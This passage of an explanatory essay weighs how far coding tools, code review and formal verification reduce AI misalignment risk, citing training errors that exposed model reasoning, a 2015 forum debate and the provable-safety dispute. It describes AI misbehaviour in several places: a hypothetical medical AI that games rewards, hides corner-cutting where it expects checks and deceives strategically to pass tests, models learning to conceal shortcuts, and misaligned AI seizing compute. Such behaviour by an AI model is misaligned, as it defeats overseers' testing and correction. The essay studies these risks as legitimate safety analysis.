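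Code review seems the most likely of the everyday tools to have caught the error, but a company might need it to succeed hundreds of times. Redwood speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that no one person was responsible for all of them. A human or AI reviewer who saw only one task's code might not know that the reward function had to ignore the model's reasoning. Zietsman's experiments suggest that a team could reduce that risk by writing the rule next to every reward function.

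Dedicated methods could go further. The rule is simple enough to state exactly: for any task $x$, any answer $a$, and any two pieces of reasoning $c$ and $c'$,

$$R(x, c, a) = R(x, c', a).$$

Redwood's check tests this on examples, while a proof would cover every case. When the grader is a language model, the proof would only need to show that the code preparing the model's input never includes the reasoning. It wouldn't need to cover the model itself, so the task is far smaller than verifying an operating system.

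All of these methods need a rule to check the code against. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed during training, but Redwood attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it. If Anthropic had not decided that the reward function should ignore the reasoning, neither a type checker nor a proof could have identified the exposure as an error.

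## How far fewer defects mean less risk of misalignment

*Learning to get things right first time* (owencb, 29 May 2015), the forum post whose comments suggested promoting everyday programming tools, proposed training programmers to write code without bugs. It did so because people can usually correct a mistake and try again, but may not get a second chance if they give a powerful AI system the wrong values. In the exercises, programmers could study the code but not run it before submitting. Companies might pay for the training, or teams might compete for cash prizes. owencb hoped the training would teach a general skill of careful work that would also help people specify an AI's values.

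A commenter called John_Maxwell proposed favouring version control (software that records every change to a program), testing and type systems as part of differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. For example, a government worried about engineered diseases might fund vaccines but not research into making viruses more contagious. By this standard, a programming tool is worth promoting only if it reduces the risk from AI more than it increases that risk by helping people build AI faster.

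### Would a coding error only break the system?

Another commenter, bortels, expected coding errors to produce an AI that crashed, talked nonsense or didn't work at all. In bortels's view, a harmful AI would come from unforeseen effects in a very complex system, and better programming would do little to prevent them. Maxwell had already pointed out that some bugs subtly change a program's behaviour instead of stopping it.

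The reversed reward in GPT-2 is a clear counterexample, since the model kept writing fluently while it learned the opposite of what its developers wanted. Silent errors also made up about half of the training problems that Amazon's team found. Even if they were rare, they would matter disproportionately, because developers have to fix the errors that crash the program to finish training. If 95 of 100 errors crash the program and five are silent, only those five affect the finished model.

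But most silent errors probably just make a model less capable. When rounding erased the updates to a model's weights, for example, the model learned less but didn't acquire a different goal. To produce a dangerous misaligned system, an error would have to leave the model capable, push its behaviour in a harmful direction and go unnoticed until people relied on the model. People soon noticed the GPT-2 error because anyone who read the output could see something was wrong.

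The errors that exposed models' reasoning to the reward function are harder to notice. As far as anyone knows, they didn't give any model a harmful goal. But in Google's training run, a similar error made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts, and the same effect could hide a harmful goal from another source. bortels was probably right about most coding errors, but not about the ones that matter for safety.

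### The wrong specification

Gram_Stone, a third commenter, thought formal verification could largely deal with ordinary bugs, and that the harder problem was making sure the specification referred to what people actually value. Another commenter, Shmi, doubted that people could write a faultless specification for any complex program.

These objections don't refute the post, because owencb agreed that the danger came mainly from failing to specify the right thing in a complicated situation. A commenter, gjm, explained that the post claimed practice at writing faultless code might also make people better at specifying values. It is unclear how well the skill would transfer. If the benefit comes from practice, automatic tools might even be counterproductive, since a programmer who relies on a type checker gets less practice at avoiding the mistakes it catches.

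jacob_cannell questioned whether developers really get only one chance. They could test an AI repeatedly in a simulated world, much as engineers test missile defences that they can't try out in a real war. owencb regarded simulation as one way of getting things right the first time. It works less well if the AI can tell that it is in a simulation, a problem that missile engineers don't have.

### Which kinds of misalignment resemble bugs

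In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), Yoav Hollander considers how far the methods used to test chips and self-driving cars could help with misalignment. Hollander helped invent one of them, coverage-driven verification. With this method, testers list the features a situation can have, generate situations that combine them in many ways, check how the system behaves in each, and record which combinations they have covered. The article describes six faults in an imaginary medical AI.

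| Kind of misalignment | What the medical AI does |
|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | Marks borderline symptoms as resolved, because this earns more reward and nobody ruled it out |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Takes care only when a doctor is present, because the cases with a doctor were also the severe ones in training |
| Motivated reasoning | Prescribes an overpriced treatment that training favoured, with a sincere medical justification |
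| Knowing reward-satisfaction | Cuts corners to earn reward, although it knows that its rules forbid this |
| Partial hiding | Cuts corners and hides this only where it expects a check |
| Strategic deception | Pursues a hidden goal over many tasks and adapts its behaviour to the tests |

Hollander considers the first five faults at least partly like bugs, because testers can find them and developers can often fix them by improving the specification or the training data. To find the second fault, testers would treat severity and the presence of a doctor as separate features, so they would include severe cases with no doctor. To find the fifth, they could try unusual situations in which the model had no reason to expect a check.

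Strategic deception is different because ordinary testing assumes that the system doesn't adapt to the tests. When testers stop finding bugs in a car's software, either few serious bugs remain or the tests are missing them. A capable AI may also recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Hollander suggests testing earlier saved versions of the model, because a model may learn to deceive gradually and be easier to catch while it is still learning. This wouldn't work if the ability appeared suddenly, or if even the early versions could recognise a test.

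Foretellix's article says strategic deception "may hold most of the risk weight", but gives no estimate. Hollander also writes from experience that specification defects kill far more projects and people than implementation defects do. In one case, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from leaving a street crossing. Nobody had written a rule against this because nobody had thought a stationary robot could be dangerous.

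Even the failures that Hollander calls implementation bugs are often not coding errors. The term includes a model that behaves badly because its training covered too few cases, even if the training program worked as intended. Neither type checking nor proving that program correct would reveal the problem. If Hollander is right about where the risk lies, coding errors probably account for a small part of it. They could still contribute to strategic deception, for instance if one leaked the model's reasoning and the model learned from this to conceal its plans.

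Everyday tools can also help developers recover from faults the tools can't detect. A follow-up, *v and v takes on pacing the frontier*, recommends going back to the point where development went wrong, trying a different solution and checking that it holds up under intense training. To go back, developers need the earlier code and models, which version control is designed to keep.

### The dispute over provable safety

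Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to use proof to make some harms impossible, however intelligent an AI becomes. In Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, people would write a specification, and a powerful AI would write a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. A small program would then check the proof. Tegmark's example of such a program is only 350 lines long. People wouldn't need to trust the AI or understand the tool, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

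If the AI can't write the tool directly, Tegmark suggests training a neural network to do the job and then using another AI to turn what the network learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Ziming Liu tried this with a network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automatic system extracted the network's method as a Python program, and they proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. But addition has a short, exact specification, which nobody has for good medical advice.

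Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library for Python, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the claims in such proposals are overstated. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but the result wouldn't apply to the real model.

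Proving that an AI will do no harm requires a mathematical model of the world, and someone must show that the model is accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesizers should prove each sequence safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for other safety work. Machine learning will outperform ordinary code at some tasks, so people will keep using it and will need other ways to manage the risks. A tool can also become an agent if somebody repeatedly asks it what to do next and has a robot carry out the answers.

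Tegmark predicted that AI would transform formal verification, and agents have since proved a small operating-system kernel correct. This weakens objections about the effort that proofs require, but easier proofs don't make a model of the world more accurate. If a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in some important way, the real chance of disaster could be as high as about 1%.

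A narrower version of the proposal avoids much of this difficulty. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that lacked a digital signature from an approved authority. The proof would then cover only the machine, and biologists would decide which sequences to approve. They could still approve a harmful one by mistake, but a user couldn't bypass their decision by tricking the software. Developers could use similar proofs to limit which computers an AI can control.

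The narrower version is much more convincing because people can state its rule exactly. They can be just as exact about the rule that a reward function must ignore the model's reasoning. Developers can't yet prove that a model has good values, because nobody can define good values precisely enough.

### An estimate with one unknown factor

A rough formula for how much a programming tool reduces the risk of misalignment is

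$$\text{reduction in risk} = f \times a \times r.$$

Here $f$ is the share of the risk that would disappear if developers made no implementation defects, $a$ is the share of those defects that the tool can address, and $r$ is the tool's recall on that share, assuming that developers fix what it finds. If $f$ is 10% and $a \times r$ is 5%, the tool reduces the risk by 0.5%. If $f$ is 50% and $a \times r$ is 70%, it reduces the risk by 35%.

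| Share of risk from implementation defects ($f$) | Tool removes 5% of them | Tool removes 15% | Tool removes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 35% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The three removal rates are close to what researchers measured on ordinary bugs for static analysers, type checkers and the best AI reviewer, but rates for dangerous training errors could be very different.

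Nobody has measured $f$, and there is no obvious way to do so. The known training errors did little harm, so they are weak evidence of what would cause a disaster with a much more capable system. Companies also find and publish only some of their errors.

Many disasters would also have several causes. Suppose that 100 disasters are equally likely, of which 60 would need only a specification defect, 10 only an implementation defect, and 30 both. Perfect code would prevent 40 of them and a perfect specification would prevent 90. The two shares add up to 130%, so subtracting the specification's share from 100% would not give $f$.

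The formula also assumes that the defects a tool removes are as dangerous as the ones it misses. Suppose one of ten defects carries 91% of the risk and the others carry 1% each. A tool that finds every defect except the dangerous one has a recall of 90% but reduces the risk by only 9%. Type checkers could have this problem, since they would very likely miss a reversed reward.

Developers who already use a tool have its benefit, so promoting type checkers to a company that uses them everywhere would not reduce the risk, whatever the value of $f$. The people most likely to build a dangerous AI also have strong commercial reasons to adopt useful programming tools without encouragement.

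### The same formula for dedicated methods

Formal verification has very high recall on the defects it covers, but it covers only those that break a stated rule. Suppose, again with invented rates for every method, that these rules cover 20% of the dangerous defects and a proof exposes 95% of those. With $f$ at 10%, the risk falls by 1.9%, only slightly more than with a type checker that removes 15% of the dangerous defects. If purpose-built training checks covered 60% of the defects and found 80% of those, the risk would fall by 4.8%.

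No method that only removes implementation defects can reduce the risk by more than $f$. If $f$ is 10%, even perfect code leaves 90% of the risk. Suppose specification defects account for another 50% of the risk, and no disaster requires both kinds of defect. Preventing a fifth of the specification defects would then reduce the risk as much as perfect code would. Dedicated methods can help with specification defects too. Coverage-driven tests check how the trained model behaves, so they can expose a bad specification or a gap in the training data even if the code is correct.

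Some dedicated methods are too slow for general use. In *Learning to get things right first time*, owencb imagined a method that halves the number of bugs but lets programmers work at only 5% of their normal speed. No company would write all its software this way. But if the reward function and its surrounding code made up 1% of the work, using the method only there would increase total work by 19% (0.99 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19). Companies have little commercial reason to develop such methods, so money from people concerned about safety could make more difference to them than to type checkers.

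### Faster development and more code

A tool that prevents defects usually also saves programmers time, and AI developers can use that time to build more capable systems sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Suppose each month of preparation reduces the risk by 1%. A tool that reduces the risk by 0.5% through fewer defects would do more harm than good if it brought forward a dangerous system by more than about half a month. If the tool sped up safety research just as much, researchers might get the same work done in the shorter time, and the loss would be smaller.

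AI coding assistants also increase the amount of code. In the earlier example, this raised the total number of defects by 20%, even though there were fewer per line. If $f$ is 10% and the risk from defects grows in proportion to their number, the overall risk rises by 2%.

Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), in *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, expected that as AI wrote more of the code, people would spend less time writing software and more time testing and verifying it. They warned against accepting code because a system rates it 99% likely to be correct. If that figure were accurate and errors were independent, 100 such pieces of code would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

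Tools that find vulnerabilities have a more direct drawback, because attackers can use them too. Gros and colleagues still see a good safety argument for these tools, because if developers fix the vulnerabilities first, a misaligned AI will find it harder to break into cloud computers and take over more computing power. $f$ doesn't include this benefit, since the fixes limit what a misaligned system can do but don't make developers less likely to build one.

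Lower risk could also encourage developers to build a system they would otherwise have delayed. In the 2015 discussion, bortels argued that if better techniques reduced the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 25%, it would still be wiser not to build the AI. owencb replied that the people improving the techniques may have no way to stop others from building it. Both points can be right. If developers had a 40% chance of building the system at the higher risk and a 90% chance at the lower one, the overall chance of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 22.5%.

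Some checks do much less than others to make AI more capable as a side effect. A type checker saves time on almost every program, including those that make AI more capable. Fixing a fault in the optimiser makes training more reliable, but also produces a stronger model. A test that replaces a model's reasoning to see whether its reward changes helps developers notice if the model misbehaves, but does little to make it more capable. Such tests fit differential technological development better than most of the tools Maxwell listed.
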